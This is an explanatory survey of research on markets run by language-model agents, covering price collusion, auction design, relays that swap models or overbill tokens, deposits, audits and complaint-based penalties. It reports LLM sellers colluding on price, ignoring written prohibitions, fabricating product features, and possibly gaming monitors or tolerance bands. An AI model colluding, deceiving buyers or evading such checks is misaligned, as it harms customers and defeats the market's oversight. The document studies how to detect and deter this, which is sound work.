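In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put language-model sellers in the pricing market used by Calvano and co-authors, where the competitive price for two sellers is 1.47. Most agents used an open DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In the prompts, the researchers gave patient agents a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 and told impatient ones to consider only current profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

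| Sellers | Price | Excess over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

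Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. But their result for sellers with unequal patience lies between the results for two patient and two impatient sellers, so lower patience alone could explain it. The pair with unequal data also had less data in total, and the researchers did not test a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess, which suggests that the operator should hide rivals' prices from all sellers rather than give some sellers more data.

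Unequal model size did not weaken collusion because both agents were still patient and could still see each other's prices. In one run, the larger model held its price at about 1.82 for most of the first 344 rounds while the smaller one tried different prices. The smaller model then settled near 1.80, and the larger one undercut it by five cents without starting a price war. On average, prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but they settled at almost the same level.

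A few runs with GPT-5 mini also suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on differences between agents to prevent collusion. Prices were 57% above the competitive level when both agents were patient, 36% above it when their patience differed, and 42% above it when they had unequal data.

The number of sellers matters more, although going from two to three did not help. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge in this market. The percentages for larger markets are too low because the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Prices were actually about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. Prices never settled with five sellers, and the 1.51 in the table is an average of the lowest prices in the final round.

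Adding a seller that sets prices at random can weaken tacit collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller that drew random prices around 1.47 to a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, slightly below the three-seller competitive price of 1.38. A market operator could run such a seller itself, but it would then compete with the sellers it serves. In a permissionless market, the operator would also have to check that one party isn't posing as several sellers.

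### Auction format and feedback

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learning buyers that each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The buyers kept no record of past auctions except a running estimate of each bid's long-run profit. After a million auctions, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule.

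First-price bids stay low for the following reason:

1. Both agents bid 0.30 and each wins half the time.
2. One of them discovers that 0.35 wins every auction. The other starts losing, tries different bids and eventually bids 0.35 too.
3. Each again wins half the time but now pays more. Both still have a high estimate for 0.30, from the time when they shared the wins at that price, so they drift back to it.

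In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so the winner has no reason to lower it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started bidding agents at 0.40, bids rose to the competitive level in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price auctions.

The seller can weaken tacit collusion in a first-price auction by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. An agent can then see that a bid of 0.30 would have lost to one of 0.35, so it lowers its estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.30. With this feedback, bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price rule.

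Kolumbus and Nisan found competitive prices only in first-price auctions, which seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, but the two studies used different agents. Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents already used the payoff that every bid would have earned, which is the information the feedback provides. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents also had equal values, so neither was sure to lose the second-price auction and stop learning.

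Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, compared several kinds of bidding software and found that no auction format was always best. Q-learners with fixed values produced about the same revenue in first-price and second-price auctions, unlike in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. Contextual bandits, which also account for the circumstances of each auction, produced more revenue in second-price auctions, while budget-pacing algorithms produced more in first-price auctions. When bidders had no budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any other factor.

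The second-price rule also makes it easier for bidders to take turns winning at a very low price. Suppose two buyers value an item at 1 and go back to competitive bidding forever if one of them wins out of turn. In a first-price auction, a buyer that wins out of turn gains almost 1 now but gives up its later turns, which are worth δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²). Taking turns is therefore stable if

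δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1,

which means δ must be at least 0.62. In a second-price auction, the buyer whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only its rival's minimum bid. The rival would have to pay 0.95 to win out of turn, so it gains almost nothing, and the arrangement is stable for nearly any δ. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners could not take turns because they didn't remember who had won the last auction. A language model can remember this, and it might also be able to pay the other members of a ring.

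For language-model bidders, a first-price auction with feedback therefore seems safer. But with only two bidders, the lowest winning bid reveals the rival's bid, and agents with memory could use it to monitor each other, as Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn. The operator could instead report how each possible bid would have performed on average over many auctions. Bichler and colleagues used similar summaries in an experiment where prices fell close to cost, but this kind of feedback would need testing in auctions.

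### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

A marketplace can also use its search results to reward price cuts. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) analyzes two ways to do this.

The simpler rule shows each customer only the cheapest sellers. If sellers don't collude, they compete to be shown and prices fall to cost. But patient sellers can still collude. Suppose the market shows one seller at a time. Each of *n* colluding sellers gets 1/*n* of the monopoly profit on average, while a seller that undercuts gets all of it once and nothing afterward. Collusion is stable if the sellers' discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.8 for five sellers. Agents that trade often are probably more patient than that. If sellers collude, customers are worse off than without the rule, because the slightly lower monopoly price doesn't make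 up for having fewer products to choose from.

The stronger rule protects a seller from retaliation after it cuts its price. The cheapest seller becomes the only one customers see. It keeps this position in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin.

Suppose three sellers offer the same data query, which costs each of them 4 to provide, and buyers will pay up to 10. If all three charge 10 and share the sales equally, each earns an average of 2 per query. If a rival must undercut a seller by more than 7 to take its position, a seller that charges 7 can never lose that position, because no rival can charge less than zero. It earns 3 on every query, so leaving the cartel is more profitable however patient the seller is. In Johnson and colleagues' model, sellers then compete for the position until the price falls to cost.

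Johnson and colleagues also simulated two Q-learning sellers with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. When the products were quite different, showing every customer only one seller reduced both prices and customers' surplus by 7%. When the products were similar, prices fell by 8% and surplus rose by 35%. The stronger rule raised surplus by more than 75% in some cases. In the 2023 version of the paper, they explain that such rules prevent the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profits.

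A margin large enough to break up collusion can also keep out better sellers. In the example, even a newcomer with no costs could not displace a seller that charges 7. The operator could reopen the position from time to time, but that might make long-term collusion profitable again. Ranking by price also works only if the offers are otherwise comparable, which is more likely for a standard data query than for a security report.

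The operator may not want lower prices either. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that a monopoly platform that takes a commission on sales has a direct incentive to keep prices high. Johnson and colleagues find that steering can raise both the platform's profit and customers' surplus, depending on how the platform charges.

### Prohibitions and penalties

Telling agents not to collude has had very different effects. Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5 mini agents this instruction, and prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. Garra used a prompt that had led to high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments and added a warning that the market was monitored. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.24.

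In *Institutional AI*, a written prohibition on collusion had almost no effect. Two sellers chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each specializing in a different one. The study ran each condition 90 times and scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialization and market concentration exceeded the competitive level.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
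|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published rules with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

For pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers, the prohibition raised the average score from 2.93 to 3.60, although the same model had obeyed Keppo and colleagues' instruction. This may be because a model can easily recognize a high price as collusive, whereas specializing in one product looks like ordinary business. Sellers' principals control the prompts and have little reason to add such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone could check whether they had.

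In *Institutional AI*, a program imposed penalties without relying on sellers' goodwill. It monitored output and market shares for signs of collusion, and every seller received a notice of its status each round. The program first issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Sellers could earn credits toward lower fines by competing again.

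In theory, such penalties deter collusion if

*q* · *S* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is the extra profit from collusion per round, *q* is the probability that the program detects it and *S* is the cost of the penalty. If collusion adds 5 per round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost at least 20.

Of the 90 runs with penalties, 81 had at least one warning or sanction, so the system often corrected sellers' behavior rather than deterring it. The score relied on the same kinds of measures as the program, so some sellers may have learned to avoid only the patterns being measured. The paper acknowledges that sellers could game fixed thresholds.

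Garra tested a penalty without telling the sellers about it. The market kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged, multiplied it by a detection probability that rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents saw only their reduced profit, yet the price index fell to 0.08. The experiment had only seven runs per condition and used one model. To calculate the penalty, the operator would need to know the competitive price, which depends on sellers' private costs. A seller that can change its identity can also avoid fines unless the operator holds a deposit.

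### What an audit can prove

An operator that doesn't know the competitive price can check whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its rivals charged. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed such an audit in 2024. For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates whether a different price would have earned more in the same rounds, much as in the definition of swap regret. A colluding seller fails the audit because undercutting its rivals would have been more profitable.

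Suppose two sellers with a cost of 4 cents both charge 9 cents and split ten customers, so each earns 25 cents. If prices must be whole cents, either seller could have charged 8 cents, won all ten customers and earned 40 cents, so its regret is 15 cents. But if the seller claims a cost of 7 cents, its calculated profit is 10 cents at either price, and its calculated regret is zero. The auditor therefore needs an upper limit on plausible costs, which a marketplace for agents might estimate from the price of computation. The auditor also needs to know how many customers a lower price would have attracted, and a seller that never changes its price produces no data about this.

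The audit can't distinguish collusion from a failure to learn, but customers overpay in both cases. An agent can also pass the audit when prices aren't competitive, as the losing agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction would.

Auditors can get price records more easily, but these are harder to interpret. Both Garra and Fish and colleagues used a regression to test whether sellers follow their rivals' previous prices, as they would if they punished price cuts. In Garra's data, when a rival's price was one cent lower, a seller's next price was 0.08 cents lower under the prompt that led to high prices and 0.17 cents lower under the other prompt, where prices averaged below the competitive level. The test therefore found stronger signs of punishment in the more competitive market.

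Rawat describes a similar problem in auctions. Bidders that save their budgets bid low, which can look like collusion in the data. An operator that responded by switching from a first-price to a second-price auction would probably reduce its revenue further.

Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market gives better evidence of whether sellers punish price cuts, but it requires access to the sellers' software. Sellers in a permissionless market don't have to provide that access.

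### How competition law treats pricing agents

US and EU law prohibit price fixing whether people or software carry it out. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires some kind of agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Neither prohibits a firm from independently watching its rivals and choosing a high price. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Rawat describes the law on algorithms that reach high prices on their own as unsettled.

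The clearest cases involve people who used software to coordinate. Johnson and colleagues cite the US case against Topkins, an online seller, and the EU case about Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking platform. Eturas had told travel agencies in a message that it was capping discounts. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they distanced themselves from it. A marketplace that recommends a minimum price to sellers' agents could create the same problem for those sellers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines hold firms responsible for the algorithms they use, just as they are for their employees.

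Regulators have also focused on shared data and software. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of nonpublic information from competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their result for unequal data as support for this approach. A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts pricing software that several competitors use and that draws on competitors' data. It applies when the software is part of an anticompetitive agreement or when someone coerces a firm into adopting the recommended price. Two agents that learn separately to charge high prices may therefore fall outside all these rules.

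*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a better pricing algorithm can raise prices across a competitive market without collusion, and that antitrust law can't solve this problem. A marketplace has more freedom than a court to respond, because its terms of service can penalize a pattern of prices without proof of an agreement.

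## Paying for work whose quality the buyer cannot check

A truthful auction can pick the seller that plans to do the worst work. Suppose seller C in the security check example can invent a report for 1 tenth of a cent instead of doing the check for 9. If C bids 1, it wins, receives A's bid of 4 and makes a profit of 3. The bid is truthful in the technical sense, because 1 is C's actual cost.

Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one party chooses an action that the other pays for but can't observe. In agent markets, a seller might secretly run a cheaper model, bill for more tokens than it used, or list features it doesn't offer.

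### A cheaper model under the same name

Many agents use language models through relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model but runs the 70-billion-parameter version.

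In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers using fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to set questions with the known response patterns of many models. Eleven offerings (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled test, the method missed 5% of swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. However, four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model from the same family, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to run.

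The same study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. But the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three cases, so a changed setting or instruction may have caused the drop. Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a swap. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on a set of hard science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but differ on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%).

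In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that recognized 97% of GPT-5's answers when they came from OpenAI. When answers came from nine relays that offered the model, the classifier identified between 13% and 97% of them as GPT-5's, depending on the relay.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, which covers current models. The researchers sent 20 relays questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). At the worst relay, requests for Opus 5 returned correct answers to 41% of the questions, compared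 with 100% through Anthropic. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, the researchers flagged six of the same nine relays and two new ones. A low score doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, because instructions the relay adds can also make a model refuse or fail.

Wu and colleagues mixed real answers with answers from cheaper models to see how easily a relay could hide a partial swap. The table shows how often their test flagged the mixture.

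| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% swapped | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

These rates are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions partly because these substitutes had failed on them. Even so, a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's would usually have passed.

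### Overstated tokens

Most providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and proves that, among rules that price each token separately, only pricing a token in proportion to its number of characters removes the provider's incentive to misreport.

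*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out that most major providers bill for a model's reasoning but show only the final answer. The buyer therefore can't check the charge for reasoning by counting characters. A service built from agents can overstate both the tokens it used and the number of calls it made, according to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025).

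Researchers have proposed several audits. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to its hidden tokens with cryptographic hashes, and the buyer checks a sample of them without seeing the text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a statistical test for an outside auditor. The test detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs and kept the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider can pass both kinds of audit and still overbill, because the evidence comes from the provider.

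A buyer with access to the official service can at least compare bills. Wu and colleagues found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported about 4,400. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five relays, and it did charge for the extra tokens. These figures don't prove false counting, because the relays may have added thousands of tokens of instructions to each request. Lin and colleagues found more direct overcharging. Most relays in their study charged what their published prices implied, but two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

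A provider can also report an accurate count but make the answer longer than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The auditor asks a question once normally and once with an instruction that lengthens the answer. If the provider is already padding its answers, the instruction adds much less length than usual. On open models, the test detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with false alarms below 2%. Seven of 15 commercial services showed the pattern. Some of them may have asked the model for fuller answers in good faith, but Chen and colleagues argue that buyers should decide whether to pay for the extra length.

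A flat price per job, as under x402, removes the seller's reason to pad answers or overstate token counts. But the seller keeps everything it saves by running a cheaper model or stopping early.

### How large a deposit honesty needs

One remedy is to make sellers leave a deposit that they lose if the market catches them cheating. Suppose a seller charges 1 cent per call. The advertised model costs it 0.8 cents and a cheaper one costs 0.2 cents, so a swap saves $0.006. As with fines for collusion, the expected penalty must be at least the gain from cheating. If that gain is *g* per call and the market checks a random share *q* of calls, the deposit *D* must satisfy

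*D* ≥ *g*/*q*.

If the market checks 1% of calls, the deposit must be at least $0.006/0.01 = $0.60. That is 60 times the price of the call. An honest seller earns $0.002 per call, so it would need 300 calls to earn that much.

More frequent checks reduce the deposit but cost more. The table assumes that each check reruns the call at a cost of 0.8 cents.

| Share of calls checked | Deposit needed | Cost of checks per call |
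|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.60 | 0.008 cents |
| 10% | $0.06 | 0.08 cents |
| 100% | $0.006 | 0.8 cents |

Automatically checking 1% of calls is cheap. But if a person charges $1 to review a security report, checking 1% of reports adds an average of one cent to the cost of each, which doubles the price of a one-cent report.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of calls a seller can complete before the first check comes back. If it cheats on all *n* of them, it gains *n* · *g*, and the chance that at least one check catches it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The deposit must therefore be at least

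*n* · *g* / [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

With 1% of calls checked, this is $0.95 for 100 calls and $60 for 10,000. Most of the x402 payees that Ling and colleagues counted had earned less than $60 in total.

Honest sellers also lose money when checks wrongly flag their work. Suppose a check catches 80% of swaps but also flags 5% of honest calls. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 75 percentage points per check, so the deposit must rise to $0.006/(0.01 × 0.75) = $0.80. An honest seller expects to lose 0.01 × 0.05 × $0.80 = $0.0004 per call, a fifth of its profit. Changing the share of calls checked doesn't reduce this loss, because fewer checks require a proportionally larger deposit.

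The required deposit is larger if the market relies on a statistical test of the seller's answers instead of checking individual calls. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes swapping a small share of calls as the hard case, because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. Suppose a seller handles 10,000 calls between tests, and the test detects swaps at the rates Wu and colleagues found for Astra and Luna. Swapping every call saves $60 and is certain to fail the test, so a $60 deposit is enough to deter it. Swapping a quarter of the calls saves $15, but the test catches it only 4% of the time, so the deposit would have to be $375.

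### Escrow and pay by result

With escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. If the buyer is the evaluator, it can reject good work and keep both the work and the money. An independent evaluator paid a flat fee also creates moral hazard, since it can approve everything without reading it. Suppose the work is a report that costs the evaluator 0.3 cents to read, 10% of reports are bad, and someone rechecks 1% of the evaluator's decisions. An evaluator that approves without reading is wrong only when the report is bad, so it has a 0.1% chance of being caught on each report. To make reading worthwhile, the deposit it loses when caught must be at least $3.

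If the buyer can observe success, for example because code passes its tests, it can pay only for successful work. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) applied this standard remedy to language models. A provider that receives *w* for each success will choose the better model if

*w* ≥ (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where *c*₁ and *p*₁ are the better model's cost and success rate, and *c*₂ and *p*₂ are the cheaper model's.

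Paying only for successful work can be expensive. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) cites benchmark results in which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, while Opus cost 3.36 times as much. If Sonnet costs 1 per task, the buyer must pay 2.36/0.11, or about 21.5, per success for the provider to earn as much from using Opus as from using Sonnet. With Opus, that averages 13.1 per task, nearly four times what the model costs to run. The buyer could recover the excess by charging the provider a fee in advance, but that fee is effectively a deposit.

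Velasevic and colleagues also show that such contracts can fail when the buyer is free to leave. If a buyer needs only one success and leaves once it gets it, the provider receives a single payment whichever model it uses. The provider expects to spend 3.36/0.61 = 5.5 to get that success with Opus but only 1/0.50 = 2 with Sonnet, so it uses Sonnet. Under a contract that pays only if every task succeeds, the buyer may instead leave after the first failure. The provider then never gets paid and has no reason to spend money on quality.

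Their solution bases the payment on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results so far would be with each model. In the benchmark example, a success multiplies the ratio in favor of Opus by 0.61/0.50 = 1.22, and a failure multiplies it by 0.39/0.50 = 0.78. They prove that such a contract can make the better model the more profitable choice no matter when the buyer stops, and that it does so with the lowest possible maximum payment. This maximum rises when the better model costs more or when the two models' results are harder to tell apart. The buyer has to know both models' success rates to set the payments exactly, but the researchers also give an approximation for buyers that don't.

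Inspecting results costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that start with a cheap check and pay for a thorough one only when it is worthwhile. In one calculation with real evaluation data, a good answer was worth $2 to the buyer, and the cheap check was the answer's length. Under the best contract, the buyer sent short answers to human reviewers and paid $0.47 for each one they preferred to a reference answer. The buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without human review. The buyer gained $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that did not use the cheap check to decide when to pay for the thorough one.

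A buyer who can commit to random inspections can always save money by inspecting half as often and paying twice as much after a good inspection. Saig and colleagues show that no contract is therefore best, because the buyer can repeat this step until inspections almost never happen and the promised payment is enormous. The deposit formula has the same problem, so in practice how much a buyer can credibly promise or a seller can deposit limits how rare checks can be.

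Language models seem willing to use contracts like these. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as buyers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust.

### Repeating the work or proving what ran

In re-execution, someone else runs the same job and compares the results. This works well for a data query with one right answer. It is harder for language models because they can give different answers to the same prompt and the checker needs access to the advertised model. An honest provider may also use slightly different settings from the checker's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit of 80 answers that flagged 78% of model swaps and 8% of cases where the provider had only slightly changed the model's randomness setting.

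With hardware attestation, a secure chip signs a record of the program it ran. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider proves mathematically that a particular model produced the output. Either can replace sampling and large deposits, but both need the provider's cooperation. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider's signature on an answer doesn't verify the bill, and that a signature on a token count doesn't show that the count is correct.

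Neither method shows whether the work is good. Even a perfect proof that Claude Opus 5 wrote a security report doesn't show that the report found the flaw in the token, so for a job like this, somebody still has to judge the content.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Peer prediction pays reviewers according to how well their judgments match each other, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Suppose half of all security reports are good, and two reviewers each judge a report correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both are honest, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one instead states the opposite of what it believes, the probability falls to 0.32, so a reviewer earns more by being honest if the other reviewer is honest.

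But two reviewers that call every report good without reading it always agree. To fix this, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 subtracting the rate at which the reviewers' answers match on different jobs from the rate at which they match on the same job. Reviewers that always answer "good" then score 1 − 1 = 0, while honest ones score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

This remedy fails when reviewers share errors. Suppose both reviewers are copies of one model that misjudges the same 20% of reports. They always agree on the same report, and their verdicts on different reports match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times as much as the independent reviewers. They are no more accurate, but sellers of reviews earn more under this payment rule if they all use the same model.

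Adding more copies of the same reviewer doesn't reduce errors either. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of nine independent reviewers is wrong about 2% of the time, but a majority of nine identical ones is still wrong 20% of the time. A market could require reviewers to use different models, but it would have to verify which models they used, because reviewers have the same incentive as other sellers to substitute cheaper models.

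Different models can also share a weakness. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models from three developers to choose between an honest product listing and the same listing with invented features added. Every model picked the dishonest listing at least 80% of the time. The models couldn't check the features, so preferring the longer list was understandable, but a panel of such reviewers would often agree on the dishonest listing.

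### Penalties based on complaints

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether a platform can deter sellers from inventing features when it never learns which features are real. They built simulated markets from the catalogs of 3,350 real brands. A language model wrote each seller's listing, given the rivals' listings and some of the product's real features. The researchers counted a feature as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the current best models.

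The prompt told the agents to list only features that the product had, but under competitive pressure they fabricated features in 63% to 80% of listings. The pressure came from text that contradicted this instruction. One version made beating competitors the agent's only objective, and another added, "Ignore generic disclaimers." The rates therefore show that a competing instruction can override a request for honesty, but they don't measure how often sellers would lie without a competing instruction.

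The most effective of six ways to word the request was a warning that false claims lead to complaints and penalties. Under the first kind of pressure, the warning lowered fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but the rate stayed at 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

The platform sees only each seller's complaint rate:

*D* = *p*₁ · *H* + *p*₀ · (1 − *H*) + noise.

Here *H* is the harm to buyers, which rises with the share of invented features and with the seller's reputation, because trusted sellers reach more buyers. A misled buyer complains with probability *p*₁, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability *p*₀. If *p*₁ is 60% and *p*₀ is 5%, an honest seller has a complaint rate of about 5%, and a seller with *H* = 0.4 has a rate of about 27%.

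The researchers' penalty, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), lowers a seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, by

*P* = *c* · (1 + λ*r*) · max(0, *D* − τ).

The tolerance band τ allows for a normal rate of mistaken complaints. In the experiment it was about 7.5%, so the honest seller above loses no reputation. The constant *c* sets the severity of the penalty. The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, because buyers tend to question their claims less. With λ = 3.6, as in the experiment, and *c* = 0.5, a seller with a complaint rate of 27% loses 0.27 of its reputation when *r* is 0.5 and 0.45 when *r* is 1.

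A platform would have trouble setting λ and τ. The value of λ depends on how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They propose setting τ by looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints, which assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Their results suggest that this assumption may not hold in a market of competing language models.

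Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other penalties, including a constant one and three established ways of tracking complaints or ratings. The table shows how much of its normal sales an honest seller kept.

| Penalty | Honest seller's sales |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Three established methods | 96% each |
| Constant penalty | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |

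Welfare here is the negative of the sum of two losses: the share of buyers misled by false claims and the share of sales that honest sellers lost. A platform with full information would remove every false claim and score 0. CARP came closest to this benchmark with all four models and closed most of the gap. But every seller in this comparison also received a second intervention, SPARC, so the result doesn't show what the penalty would achieve alone.

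SPARC is a short note that appears in a seller's prompt after the seller's reputation falls. It says that something the agent changed in its last listing is hurting its sales and tells the agent to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. To separate the effects, the researchers also ran markets in which sellers received a neutral note of about the same length at the same times, with and without the penalty.

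Adding the penalty hardly changed how much agents fabricated when they received the neutral note. SPARC and the penalty together reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones, when the note stayed in the prompt after the first loss. When the note disappeared after one round, agents began to fabricate again as soon as their reputation recovered. Explaining the rule in advance was less effective. Agents often wrote that their claims had cost them sales, but about half of the features they added were still false.

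Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, since the note never asks for honesty. But the note also tells the agent what caused the loss and what to do about it, so the experiment doesn't show that these models could work this out themselves. The deposit formula assumes they can. A seller that doesn't connect a lost deposit with its cheating may keep cheating however large the deposit is, although the penalty still protects buyers by sending them to other sellers.

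A platform usually can't edit a seller's prompt, but it could send a similar note with each change in rating. The seller's principal would have reason to let the agent read the note, because it helps restore sales.

A seller that understands the formula can exploit the tolerance band by lying just enough to stay inside it. If the band is *m* times wider than the normal rate of mistaken complaints, so that τ = (1 + *m*) · *p*₀, the harm it can cause without a penalty is

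*H* = *m* · *p*₀/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

With *p*₁ = 60%, *p*₀ = 5% and *m* = 0.5, this is about 4.5%. If mistaken complaints rise to 20%, it becomes 25%. The agents in the experiment were told to stay just under the limit, but they fabricated 47% to 77% of their added features and lost their reputations. A more capable model might find the limit. The formula also assumes that complaints come from real customers, not from a rival's spare accounts.

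## Ratings when a new identity costs almost nothing

A good rating works like a deposit that the seller doesn't have to pay in advance. If buyers prefer well-rated sellers, a seller that is caught cheating loses future sales. Complaint-based penalties such as CARP rely on the same loss.

### What a seller has to lose

Let *g* be the extra profit from cheating for one day, and *q* the probability that buyers find out. Let *V* be the present value of the seller's future profits with its good rating, and *V*′ their value after exposure. Honesty pays if

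*q* · (*V* − *V*′) ≥ *g*.

The seller in the deposit example earned 0.2 cents per call and could save another 0.6 cents by running a cheaper model. At 100 calls a day, it earns 20 cents a day honestly, and a day of cheating adds 60 cents. If it values tomorrow's profit at 99% of today's, its future profits are worth 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980 cents, or $19.80. If exposure ends its business, a detection probability of just over 3% is enough to keep it honest.

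The seller can avoid this loss by whitewashing, which means dropping the name with the bad record and registering a new one. If the new name gets 100 calls the next day, *V*′ equals *V*, and cheating pays even if buyers always find out. Cheating is less attractive if buyers avoid new names for a while. Four days without sales would deter the seller if buyers always find out, but it would take 13 days if they find out only a quarter of the time.

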